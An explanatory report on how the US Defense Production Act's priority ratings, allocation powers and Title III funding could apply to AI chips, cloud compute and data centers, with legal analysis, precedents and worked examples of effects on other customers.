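# The Defense Production Act and AI: priority ratings, allocation and Title III funding for compute and developers

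## What does the Defense Production Act allow, and why does it matter for AI compute?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (the Act) is a United States federal law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. The president can put government orders ahead of a firm's other business, control the distribution of scarce goods and services, and pay firms to expand production. Presidents have used the Act for munitions, vaccines, infant formula and electrical repairs after hurricanes. The same powers may apply to the chips and data centers used for artificial intelligence (AI), although Congress wrote most of the Act long before modern chips and data centers existed.

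As of 4 December 2026, most of the Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. The stopgap funding bill in the Congressional Record (2026) set that date, and the bill became law in September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

### Origins and surviving powers

Congress passed the Act in September 1950 so that the Truman administration could meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), a Congressional Research Service analyst's testimony to a House subcommittee, describes how the original law was much larger than the present one. Four of its seven titles let the government requisition property, set ceilings on prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real-estate credit.

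Those four titles expired before the war ended. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress kept only Titles I, III and VII at the first renewal in 1953. The annotated text of the U.S. Congress's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) shows that the powers over prices, wages and labor disputes ended on 30 April 1953, and the power to requisition ended on 30 June. Congress repealed the expired titles in 2009.

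This loss matters for AI because a president cannot use the Act to take ownership of a data center or cap what a cloud company charges for computing time. Section 104 of the current law rules out wage and price controls unless Congress first authorizes them by joint resolution. The remaining powers let the government decide whom a firm serves first and where scarce goods go, provide funding, and gather some information.

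**Title I** contains the compulsory powers, in section 101. The president may require a firm to perform certain contracts before all others, and may require any firm capable of the work to accept them. Officials do this by placing a priority rating on a contract or order, which obliges the supplier to perform it ahead of unrated work. The president may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities", which means controlling how a whole stock of goods, or a facility's capacity, is distributed or used. The priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the government cannot use a rating to force an engineer to work.

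The government has long used Title I for civilian purposes. Levin counted 515 rated orders and contracts that the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued between late August and the end of November 2017 to provide housing and restore electrical systems after a series of hurricanes. In April 2020 the health department used Title I in a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. The ventilator contract is the more suggestive precedent for AI because it went to a car maker.

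**Title III** is voluntary for companies. The government uses loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and similar help to encourage them to create or expand production that national defense requires. The Department of Defense uses Title III most often. It reported four active projects in 1994, 37 in 2013 and 56 in 2024, and its recent investments include microelectronics.

**Title VII** contains the definitions, the expiry date and two further powers. The president may demand information from firms, a power the Commerce Department uses to survey industries. He may also bring competitors together in voluntary agreements, which give firms that follow the rules a defense against antitrust claims. In June 2026 President Trump invoked the voluntary-agreement power to address bottlenecks in munitions production, as CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost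 weapons manufacturing*.

### What counts as national defense

The powers in Titles I and III all depend on the meaning of "national defense". In section 702, the U.S. Congress defined it as "programs for military and energy production or construction", military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". The definition also covers emergency preparedness under the main federal disaster-relief law and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Congress has widened the definition over the years, most recently in 2009, when it added homeland security and infrastructure assistance abroad.

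The Act's definition of "national defense" does not mention AI. This hardly matters when the armed forces want computing for their own systems, because the military wording covers the purchase, but civilian uses need more justification.

The energy part of the definition could cover some AI infrastructure. Large data centers need power plants, transformers and transmission lines, and building those is energy construction in the ordinary sense. The current administration already relies heavily on this part of the definition. On 20 April 2026, President Trump issued five determinations that opened Title III support for coal and baseload power, large-scale energy infrastructure, grid equipment, petroleum and natural gas, according to Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action*. Grid equipment bought under that program could end up serving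 data centers. The data center itself is harder to call an energy program because it consumes electricity and produces none. A government lawyer would have to rely on the phrase "any directly related activity", which is a weaker argument the further an item is from power generation, as chips are.

Critical infrastructure protection probably gives officials more room to use the Act. Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", so vital that their degradation or destruction would have a debilitating impact on national security, which includes economic security and public health or safety. Officials could argue that they need computing to defend hospitals, banks or the power grid against cyberattack. They could also argue that the largest data centers have themselves become critical infrastructure. The second argument would help the government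 protect a data center from sabotage or theft, but it would do little to help the government stop the owner's own work there unless officials could show that the work endangered some other vital system.

Whichever wording they choose, officials have to identify a program, because the Act defines "national defense" as programs and directly related activities. A general belief that AI is important or dangerous does not meet that definition.

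The other definitions are less of an obstacle. "Materials" include components and products, so an AI chip easily qualifies. "Facilities" include nearly every type of building and the services that go with using it, so they cover data centers. "Services" include effort needed for the use of an industrial resource or a critical technology item, which covers rented computing time. A trained model, which is stored as a very large file of numbers, is harder to classify.

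### Who holds the powers

President Obama's *Executive Order 13603* (2012), which is still in effect, delegates the Title I powers to six cabinet secretaries, each for a class of resources. Presidents therefore do not sign each rated order themselves. The executive order has no category for computing, so the last column below applies its categories to AI.

| Department | Resources | What this could mean for AI |
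|---|---|---|
| Commerce | All materials, services and facilities not listed below, including construction materials | Chips, memory, servers, cloud services, data-center buildings |
| Energy | All forms of energy | Electricity, and fuel for generating it |
| Defense | Water resources | Cooling water |
| Transportation | Civil transportation | Delivery of equipment |
| Health and Human Services | Health resources | Little |
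| Agriculture | Food, livestock, plant and veterinary resources, distribution of farm equipment and fertilizer | Little |

Commerce is the main department for chips because it has authority over everything the executive order does not assign to another department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), the rules for rated orders in industrial goods and services. The bureau also administers export controls on advanced chips, so it already deals with much of the industry.

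Commerce cannot act alone, however. Under section 202 of the White House order, the Title I powers may support only programs that a designated secretary has found, in writing, to be necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Secretary of Defense makes that finding for military programs, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for all others. If a civilian agency wanted chips to test AI models for dangerous abilities, the chips would fall under Commerce, but the finding would most likely have to come from Homeland Security. If the military wanted the same chips, the secretaries behind the two programs would have to agree on which was more urgent, and any dispute they could not settle would go to the president. For control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the department in charge of the resource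 makes the finding, and the president must approve it.

In practice, the buyer often places the rating. For example, Commerce can authorize the Pentagon to rate its own contracts for approved programs. For Title III, however, the order gives the tools to the head of each agency that buys for national defense. It also makes the Secretary of Defense manager of the DPA Fund, the Treasury account that pays for Title III support.

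Section 101(c) of the Act provides a separate priority and allocation power to maximize domestic energy supplies, which Executive Order 13603 had delegated mainly to Commerce. In March 2026, the White House's *Executive Order No. 14391* let the Secretary of Energy use this power too, independently of Commerce. *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), by the law firm Covington, suggests that energy-related uses of the Act might gradually move to the Energy Department, which could affect the energy supply of data centers.

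### Compute, training and running

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips designed for the calculations these models need. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. An accelerator performs very large numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, and it needs fast memory close by so that it does not sit idle waiting for data. Manufacturers therefore package accelerators with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a shortage of that memory can delay finished chips just as a shortage of processors can. Operators install the chips in servers, link the servers with fast networks and house them in data centers, which need cooling and a large, steady supply of electricity.

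No single company controls this chain. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the accelerators that AI developers buy, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors, mostly in Taiwan. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make the memory. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta own many of the largest data centers. Google also designs its own accelerators and is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic are also frontier developers, but they rent much of their capacity from other companies.

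A government that needs compute would have to decide which companies to approach, because each type can supply something different. A chip designer can offer future deliveries. A cloud company has machines already running, but most are committed to customers. A developer that rents compute has no hardware to hand over, but it can give up some of the computing time it has contracted for.

Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text or other data and gradually adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behavior, to improve its outputs. Training one of the most capable models can occupy many thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request or carry out a task, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

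Training a model takes far more compute than producing one answer with it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one) in the training data, while running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train and about 2 × 10¹⁴ to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. Training it would therefore take as much compute as about 30 billion such answers. A popular service can reach that total, so a developer may well use more compute running a model than training it.

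The same accelerators can often do both training and inference, which makes it harder to regulate training. Some modern training methods have the model attempt tasks repeatedly and adjust it according to the results, so much of the computation in a training run is inference. A supplier learns almost nothing from an order for 10,000 accelerators about which use the buyer intends. A finished model is also easy to copy. Taking chips away from its developer after the training run may limit how many people the model can serve, but the model still exists.

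### The aims that the Act might serve

The first aim is to get computing capacity for government purposes. The military may want it for planning or intelligence, and a civilian agency may want it to test models or to keep essential services running in an emergency. This is close to the Act's traditional use, in which the president moves a public program ahead of other customers for something it needs. It would not necessarily make anyone safer, since a government with a great deal of compute could use it to train a dangerous model of its own.

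The second aim is to slow dangerous training or attach conditions to it. Officials might believe that a planned run would produce a model able to carry out severe cyberattacks, and might want the developer to wait until it has better safeguards. The Act fits this aim less well because the government would be trying to reduce an activity. Congress's declaration of policy refers to diverting materials and facilities "from ordinary use to national defense purposes". Moving accelerators from a risky run to an air-defense project fits those words, but leaving them idle is much harder to justify under them. However, section 101 lets the president allocate "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he deems necessary or appropriate, and a limit on what an owner may train could count as one of those conditions. Whether the Act permits such a limit depends largely on whether that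 broad clause can extend it beyond the purpose Congress declared.

A separate aim is to pay for safety capacity, meaning the equipment, facilities and services used to test, secure, monitor or study AI systems, such as a secure laboratory for examining a model before release. Title III is the natural tool because the government would be offering to pay firms to build something. This would be legally easier than ordering a halt to training, but officials would still have to show that national defense needs the capacity and that industry will not supply it in time without help.

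## How does a priority rating work?

A priority rating under section 101(a) of the Act is a short code on a purchase order, such as DO-A7. 15 CFR part 700 contains the DPAS rules on what the code requires for chips, servers and other industrial goods.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) updated and expanded these rules. The bureau's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) revised the definitions and the list of programs, but did not change how firms place, accept or perform rated orders. This section describes the procedure as of 1 May 2025. The eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, the government's online edition of the rules, shows a further amendment to part 700 in July 2026, so a company that receives an order should check the current wording.

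### From an approved program to a valid order

Before anyone writes an order, the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security must make a written finding about a program, which makes it an approved program. Commerce lists approved programs in a schedule to the rules and gives each a symbol, such as A1 for military aircraft, A7 for military electronics and communications equipment, and N7 for the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

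AI has no program symbol of its own. Servers for a military communications system could probably go under A7, and servers that help defend the power grid against hackers under N7. The symbol identifies the program but does not affect the order's priority, which depends on whether the letters before the symbol are DO or DX.

Commerce has authorized five agencies to place ratings on their own contracts: the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for the rest of the government. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security chose them because they most often buy industrial goods for approved programs. Anyone else must apply to Commerce for permission. A private company can apply if its purchase supports an approved program and it cannot otherwise get timely delivery.

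The government can also give priority to a contract between two private parties, as Levin explained to Congress. The Biden administration did this during the 2022 infant formula shortage, when it authorized the manufacturer Abbott to place priority orders for ingredients such as sugar and corn syrup. A cloud company trying to restore hospital computer systems after a cyberattack could in principle get the same help buying servers.

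A rated order needs four elements:

- the rating and program symbol, for example DO-A7;
- a required delivery date or dates;
- the signature, on paper or electronic, of someone authorized to sign rated orders;
- a statement that this is a rated order "certified for national defense use" and that the supplier must follow the DPAS rules.

A rated order must give a specific delivery date, so "immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count. Some government contracts fix the terms in advance and let the buyer order particular amounts later. Under these contracts, the rating takes effect when the supplier receives each specific order, regardless of the original contract's date. An agency with a general agreement to rent cloud computing would therefore have no priority until it ordered a definite amount for a specific date.

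Buyers also may not use a rating to get goods earlier or in greater quantities than they need. An agency that wants 10,000 accelerators for a program that can use only 2,000 may not rate the other 8,000.

### DO and DX orders

DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated orders. Orders with the same rating rank equally. The Defense Department keeps DX for programs of the highest national priority, and only the secretary or deputy secretary can approve a DX rating. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed an example in its rules from DX-A4, for tanks and other vehicles, to DX-A2, for missiles and space, because nobody was using DX-A4. Commerce can also issue a directive, an order to a particular company that takes precedence even over DX orders if its terms provide for that.

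The two levels differ in how fast the supplier must answer and in which earlier commitments can stand in the way.

| | DO order | DX order |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead of | Unrated orders | DO and unrated orders |
| Time to accept or reject | 15 working days | 10 working days |
| Supplier must reject the requested date if it would interfere with | DO or DX orders it has already accepted | DX orders it has already accepted |

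A buyer that places an order for emergency preparedness, and says so in the order, can set a shorter deadline. The minimum is six hours if a hazard has occurred and twelve if one is imminent. A large cyberattack on hospitals might qualify if officials treated it as such a hazard. Six hours would give a cloud company very little time to work out which customers it could move.

### When a supplier can refuse

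Under the basic rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company "shall accept every rated order received". Some exceptions require the company to refuse an order, and others let it choose whether to accept.

A supplier must refuse a delivery date that it cannot meet, but it must tell the buyer the earliest date it can manage and offer to accept the order for that date. It cannot refuse a date because it is busy with unrated work, since the purpose of the rating is to put the rated order ahead of that work. It must also refuse the requested date for a DO order if meeting it would disrupt DO or DX orders that it accepted earlier, and again offer the earliest date possible. If several orders of the same priority level arrive on one day and the supplier cannot fill them all, it accepts those with the earliest delivery dates first.

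The optional grounds protect suppliers from unreasonable demands. A company may refuse if:

- the buyer will not or cannot meet its regular terms of sale or payment;
- it does not supply the item or perform the service;
- it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years;
- the buyer, if it is not the US government, makes the item or performs the service itself;
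- accepting or performing the order would violate another Commerce rule or order under the Act or related laws.

The own-use ground could matter for AI because some large technology companies design accelerators for their own data centers. A company that had kept all of them for itself could refuse an order for them. If it had sold 5,000 in the past two years, it would have to accept rated orders for up to 5,000, or for the same share of its production if that came to more. The second ground, that the company does not supply the item, would matter if officials ordered a version of an AI model that its developer had never offered to anyone.

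The Commerce Department can override any of these grounds for refusal in a particular case, because both lists begin with the words "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". A supplier that refuses an order must give its reasons in writing, and it may not use the optional grounds to discriminate among customers.

A company that finds an order unreasonable can ask Commerce for an adjustment or exception. Commerce has 25 working days to respond, which is longer than the company has to answer the order. The company must still comply while it waits. If Commerce refuses, the company has 45 days to appeal within the department.

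### Rescheduling other customers

A supplier has to change its production schedule only if it could not otherwise meet the delivery date on the rated order.

Suppose a factory builds 100 AI servers a week and has promised the next 400 to a cloud company, for delivery over four weeks. The Pentagon then places a DO order for 150, due at the end of week six. The factory can finish the cloud company's servers in week four and build the Pentagon's in the next two weeks, so it does not need to change the cloud company's delivery schedule.

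If the Pentagon's order is due at the end of week three, the factory has to build those 150 servers first. It may also have to give the Pentagon finished servers that were waiting to ship to the cloud company. The cloud company gets its last server a week and a half late.

Now suppose that, before production begins, the factory also receives a DX order for 200 servers due at the end of week three. The factory still builds 100 servers a week, so it can finish only 300 by then. It fills the DX order and 100 servers of the DO order. The other 50 DO servers are half a week late, and the cloud company waits three and a half weeks longer than it expected.

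This factory could not finish 500 servers in three weeks under any priority rating. The company would have to reject that date and offer the end of week five, the earliest it could finish them if it did nothing else.

When accepted orders of equal rank conflict, the supplier gives priority to the one due first. If they are due on the same day, it gives priority to the one it received first. If the supplier finds that a rated order will be late, it must immediately tell the buyer, explain why and give a new delivery date. A buyer or supplier that cannot resolve a conflict can ask for special priorities assistance, in which officials help find a supplier, speed up a delivery or broker an agreement among the companies.

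A buyer can also add a rating to an order it has already placed, and the supplier must give that order preference from the day it receives notice of the change. The government could therefore move up an existing order for servers without negotiating a new contract. However, a change that significantly altered the supplier's schedule would count as a new order, which the supplier could accept or reject under the usual rules.

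### Passing the rating down to suppliers

A server factory cannot deliver on time without accelerators, so a company with a rated order must also use rated orders to buy what it needs to fill that order. This duty was still in force in June 2026, according to the eCFR's *Extension of priority ratings*. The company must normally use the same rating as its customer. In the regulation's example, a company with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system must put DO-A3 on its order for semiconductors.

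The duty continues down the supply chain. A server maker with a DO-A7 order would place DO-A7 orders for accelerators and network equipment, and the chip company would do the same with its American suppliers. A small firm several steps down would have the same duty to put the order first, even if it had never dealt with the government. Each company has to include all four elements in its own order, since the next supplier would not otherwise know that the order is rated.

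The rating covers packaging, parts that go into the product, services other than employment, and supplies for maintenance and repair. It does not automatically cover the machines in the factory, an expansion of the factory, or what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "computers when not used as production items". A company can ask for special permission to rate these.

Under the rule about computers, a server maker that buys accelerators to install in the Pentagon's servers can pass the rating on automatically. A software company that needs the same accelerators to train a model for the Pentagon would probably need permission to do so, because it will keep the hardware and deliver only the model.

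A company doesn't have to put a rating on a small purchase if it can get timely delivery without one. The limit is $125,000 or half of the government's "simplified acquisition threshold", whichever is greater. That threshold rose to $350,000 in October 2025, so the limit is now $175,000. This would cover many orders for cables and brackets but few for advanced accelerators.

If a company cannot buy parts in time to fill a rated order, it must use those it has in stock. It then has 90 days to reorder them with a DO rating, even if it used them for a DX order. This helps the company restock quickly for its other customers, but stops it from using a DX rating to get replacements ahead of somebody else's DO order.

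Ratings have no legal force outside the United States, so they do not bind suppliers abroad. Under arrangements with some foreign governments, the Defense Department can ask those countries' companies to prioritize its own contracts. The 2024 list had 16 countries, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but not Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its chips. A rated order to Nvidia would require it to fill the government's order first from the chips it receives, but would not require TSMC to make those chips sooner.

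### What the supplier gets

A supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or impose different conditions, but it does not have to offer the government a discount. So a cloud company would charge the government what it charges similar customers for the same computing, even if filling the order meant disappointing a more valuable customer.

Section 707 of the Act protects the supplier from that customer's lawsuit. A company is not liable for damages or penalties for anything it does, or fails to do, as a direct or indirect result of complying with an order under the Act. The protection applies even if a court later finds the order invalid.

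Without this protection, a supplier could face ruinous claims for putting government work first. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), the airline sued the manufacturer over the late delivery of dozens of passenger jets during the Vietnam War, when military orders had taken up parts and labor. A jury awarded the airline about $24.5 million. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals set the award aside and held that the manufacturer could rely on the Act even where officials had asked for priority informally, without placing a rated order.

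The protection covers a delay only if it results from compliance, so a company that was already running late could not blame a rated order that arrived afterwards. Section 707 is also only a defense against claims, and does not make the government pay the company's losses. The Supreme Court decided this in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), in which chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under government orders sought repayment of what they had spent settling veterans' claims.

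Section 707 provides no compensation to the displaced customer. If a cloud company gave an AI developer's accelerators to the Pentagon for three months, the developer would have to look for other capacity, probably at a higher price. It could not recover the difference from the cloud company if the delay resulted from the rated order. Its contract might give it some relief, such as the right to stop paying for computing it did not receive.

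### What the supplier risks

The criminal penalty for disobeying a rated order is small. Section 103 sets a maximum of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine has not changed since 1950, when it was worth more than $130,000 in today's money. The penalty applies only to willful violations, so an honest scheduling mistake is not a crime.

A fine of this size is trivial in the AI industry, where a single advanced accelerator can cost more than $10,000. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years, or slightly more than $10,000 a minute. If the fine were the only consequence of disobeying the government, a cloud company would lose far more money by letting down such a customer.

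The general federal sentencing law, however, can raise the maximum fine to $200,000 for an organization convicted of an offense of this grade, or to twice the gain or loss the offense caused. On a large AI contract, twice the gain or loss could be a very large sum. Managers who willfully disobeyed could also go to prison.

Some orders for the armed forces can also fall under the Selective Service Act, which carries heavier penalties. A company or officer that is required to fill such an order and willfully refuses commits a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison, a $50,000 fine, or both.

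The government's most useful remedy is probably an injunction, a court order to comply. Officials can ask for one under section 706 without first convicting anyone, and a company that ignored it could face contempt fines that grew each day. Large cloud companies also want to keep their government business, so a company would usually comply or negotiate even though the fine in section 103 is small.

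### How the government uses ratings

Most rated orders attract no attention. The typical military order goes to a company that expects it and can meet the delivery date without delaying other customers. The Defense Department estimates that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year. The Federal Emergency Management Agency placed 515 after the 2017 hurricanes, which was a large number for a civilian agency.

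Routine use also makes each rating less effective as more orders carry one. If every order at an aircraft plant is rated DO, the rating gives none of them an advantage. During the Second World War, US agencies issued so many high ratings that manufacturers could not tell which orders came first. From late 1942 the government turned to allocating steel, copper and aluminum directly. The Act contains a similar allocation power, which Commerce used in 2026 for battery scrap and tungsten, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

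The best-known rated contract of recent years is for 30,000 General Motors ventilators. The health department signed it on 8 April 2020, at about $16,300 per ventilator. General Motors had to deliver 6,132 by 1 June and the rest by the end of August, and it finished around then.

The contract does not settle whether the president can order a car maker to build medical equipment, though it is often cited as proof that he can. General Motors was already preparing to make ventilators with Ventec, a small company that had a working design, when President Trump invoked the Act against General Motors in late March. Nobody found out whether General Motors could have refused on the ground that it did not supply ventilators.

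The rating could help General Motors get scarce parts ahead of other buyers, but making the ventilators also required Ventec's design, a converted factory in Indiana, newly trained workers and nearly half a billion dollars. Even with all of these, most of the ventilators arrived after the first wave of deaths had peaked in April. An AI chip plant takes years to build, so a rating on its future output would have even less effect in an emergency.

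Vaccine production in the same pandemic showed that moving a rated order forward can delay other customers' orders. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) that officials had put ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies by December 2020. Vaccine makers and the makers of many other medicines all needed filters, tubing, sterile bags and factory time.

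In December 2020 the drug company Horizon Therapeutics announced a shortage of Tepezza, a treatment for thyroid eye disease, which can damage eyesight. Horizon's contract manufacturer, Catalent, had to give production slots to rated vaccine orders. Supplies resumed in April 2021, after the Food and Drug Administration had approved a manufacturing change that produced more vials in each slot.

Like a cloud company, Catalent rented out limited capacity to customers who depended on it, and a rated order for one customer left less for the others. In a data center, the customer who lost capacity might be an AI developer planning a risky training run, or just as easily a hospital or a laboratory testing models for safety. The rating does not distinguish between them, so the supplier would largely decide whose unrated work to delay.

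American suppliers that had to fill rated orders first had less to sell to vaccine makers abroad, including India's Serum Institute, whose chief executive complained publicly in April 2021. In June the Biden administration removed the ratings for supplies to AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, whose vaccines were not yet in use in the United States, so suppliers could decide which orders to fill first.

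Placing and later removing those ratings changed who received the filters and bags. Increasing supply required more factories and equipment, which the government had to encourage in other ways. In June 2020, for example, it awarded the glassmaker Corning $204 million to expand its production of vials.

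## Could ratings move chips and data-center capacity to the government?

A priority rating can give the government access to compute that an American company controls. It works best for cloud computing, because the machines are already running in the United States, and least well for memory and chip fabrication, which are mostly in South Korea and Taiwan. When suppliers are sold out, any capacity the government gains is taken from another customer.

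### Which suppliers a rating can reach

An agency that wants AI hardware would normally buy complete servers from a company such as Dell, which would pass the rating on to Nvidia. Nvidia places most of its orders for processors and memory abroad, where the rating has no legal force.

| Link | Who could receive a rated order | Mostly outside US jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Little |
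| Fabrication | TSMC's Arizona subsidiary, Intel | TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | Micron | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea |
| Server assembly | Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Supermicro, foreign firms' US plants | Plants in Taiwan and Mexico |
| Cloud service | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | Foreign companies' data centers abroad |
| Electricity | US utilities, power-plant owners and equipment makers | Foreign makers of transformers and turbines |

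A rating cannot speed up TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but some fabrication has moved to the United States. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary must accept rated orders like any other company in the country, and in October 2025 it produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. At that time, TSMC still did the advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, in Taiwan, so a rating could have put a government order first in Arizona without speeding up the packaging.

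Memory is harder to get. SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix announced in October 2025 that customers had already reserved its planned output for 2026. Officials could give Micron a rated order because it is an American company, but it makes much of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan. Micron could choose to send that memory to the government's supplier first, but if Taiwan or Japan ordered something else, a US rating would not settle the conflict.

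American server companies also depend on foreign factories. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build many of the machines, often in Taiwan or Mexico. A rated order would require Dell to send the government the first suitable servers Dell received, but the company could not use the rating to make a Mexican factory build them sooner.

The government could use ratings much more easily on cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle own many accelerators in the United States and rent them to the public, so they could not refuse a rated order on the ground that they do not supply the service. A company that uses its data centers only for its own models could make that argument.

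### What allied governments have promised

Outside the United States, the Pentagon has to rely on Security of Supply Arrangements, under which it can ask foreign companies to prioritize its orders. It lists 18 partner countries, including Japan and South Korea but not Taiwan or Mexico. Canada has a separate memorandum with the Commerce Department.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021), these arrangements are more likely to fail in an emergency because they are non-binding. A foreign company could have priority access to American suppliers for years and then refuse an American request when its own country needed the goods.

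In some countries, companies can sign a code of conduct and promise "every reasonable effort" to give priority. The department lists codes for seven European countries but none for Japan or South Korea. If the Pentagon wanted memory chips from SK Hynix, it would have to ask South Korea's defense ministry to ask the company. Under the Japanese arrangement, as U.S. Indo-Pacific Command described it, the two defense ministries can request faster handling when supplies are unexpectedly disrupted. That would suit a sudden shortage of missile parts better than a planned purchase of chips for a new data center.

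The arrangements cover Pentagon contracts, so a civilian agency could not use them to buy accelerators for testing AI models. Because the arrangements are reciprocal, South Korea could also ask for American accelerators for its forces. If the Pentagon and Commerce approved, an American supplier would receive another rated order that competed with those from US agencies.

Taiwan's absence matters most because TSMC makes the processors. American officials can still ask TSMC or the Taiwanese government for faster deliveries, and both have strong reasons to agree, since TSMC's largest customers are American and Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons. But a request would help least during a blockade or a war over Taiwan, the emergency that American planners fear most, because finished chips might not be able to leave the island.

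### What happens to other customers

The numbers in this example are invented. A supplier ships 100,000 accelerators a quarter, or about 1,100 a day, and has sold all its output for the next year. The Pentagon then places a DO order for 20,000, and no other customer has a rated order.

If the Pentagon's delivery date is 18 days away, the supplier has to send the Pentagon everything it ships until then. The other customers each get their accelerators about 18 days late. Because a sold-out supplier has no spare capacity to catch up, the delay lasts until it expands production or a customer cancels an order.

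A later delivery date would spare some customers any delay. If the Pentagon doesn't need its accelerators until the end of the quarter, the supplier can fill other orders on schedule for the first 73 days and fill the rated order in the last 18.

The supplier also does not have to spread the delay evenly. It could take all 20,000 accelerators from the customer at the front of the line and move that customer to the back, so that its order arrives a year late and everyone else's arrives on time. The total delay is about 7.3 million accelerator-days whether 400,000 accelerators arrive 18 days late or 20,000 arrive a year late. A supplier would probably protect its biggest customers, so a university or a start-up could wait far more than 18 extra days.

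An 18-day delay is small for a company on a two-year data center project. The government gains much more, because it would have waited a year without the rating. A rating is therefore a fairly small burden on everyone else as long as the government's order is small compared with the supplier's output. But an order for 100,000 would delay the other customers by a quarter.

A shortage of parts makes the same order more disruptive. If the supplier can get only enough memory for 70,000 accelerators a quarter, the Pentagon's order for 20,000 takes up 26 days of production. Other customers wait those 26 days on top of the delay from the memory shortage.

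The government also needs a data center with enough power to run the accelerators it buys. At about 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and the rest of the server, 20,000 accelerators need about 40 megawatts, roughly the average use of 30,000 American homes. If the government has no building with that much power, the accelerators could go unused while the customers who would otherwise have received them pay for empty data centers.

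### Ordering cloud time in place of chips

Suppose the Pentagon instead orders the use of 20,000 accelerators for 90 days from a cloud company that has 200,000 in its American data centers, all of them rented out. The government does not have to wait for a factory to make the chips, find a building or connect a power supply, and the manufacturer's waiting list does not change. The cloud company has to take a tenth of its accelerators away from other customers, who get them back after 90 days.

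Other customers lose 1.8 million accelerator-days, about a quarter as much as in the chip example. But the government has no hardware after the 90 days, whereas it could have used its own accelerators for years.

The loss is also more abrupt, because a cloud customer may lose machines it is already using, while a company waiting for new chips has to change its plans. A developer with a training run on thousands of linked accelerators might have to save the model's state, stop, and start again on a smaller cluster. A company that uses the cloud to answer customers' questions might have slower service or have to move to another region. The cloud company could limit the damage by first giving up machines it uses for its own projects or rents out with no guarantee of availability.

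Which data centers would be suitable depends on how the government plans to use the capacity. An agency that tests AI models can run many separate jobs, so it could use accelerators spread across several data centers. Training one large model usually requires thousands of accelerators connected by very fast links. A cloud company may have only a few clusters of that size, and if the government took one, the customer using it would lose the whole cluster. Classified work narrows the choice further because the data center must meet strict security standards.

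The cloud company would probably need Commerce's permission to use the rating to buy replacements, because it would keep the new accelerators. Without that permission, the government would take a share of what the company already has.

### Two proposals for using the Act

*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024), a Vanderbilt University paper, proposed that the president use the Act to buy accelerators for a government-owned cloud. The cloud would mainly serve public agencies at first and could later open to researchers and other users, who now depend on a few large companies. A priority rating would put the government's order ahead of private ones, and the DPA Fund would pay for the accelerators under Title III.

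Dodge based the legal case on critical infrastructure. The government counts information technology, including cloud computing, among its 16 critical infrastructure sectors. When Congress added critical infrastructure protection to the Act in 2003, it drew on the work of a commission that had named computing equipment and software. Officials could therefore argue that private clouds are vulnerable to cyberattack and that the country needs a public one.

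This is a good argument that cloud computing can be critical infrastructure, but it is less clear that building a new cloud would protect the existing ones. Dodge's larger aim was to weaken dominant companies' hold on AI, and competition policy is not part of the Act's definition of national defense. Homeland Security would have to base its finding on a security need, and could then rate orders for only as many accelerators as that need required.

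Dodge also argued that a public cloud would serve the Act's goal of promoting renewable energy, because AI can help choose sites for wind farms and speed up permits. This adds little to the case, since almost any general-purpose technology could help wind farms in some way, and the cloud would itself use a great deal of electricity.

The law is probably easier to satisfy on one point than Dodge suggested. According to the paper, any use of Title I requires a finding that accelerators are scarce and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing hardship in the civilian market. But the Act requires that finding only when officials want to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market. A single order for 20,000 accelerators probably would not do that, although a standing claim on a large part of Nvidia's output might.

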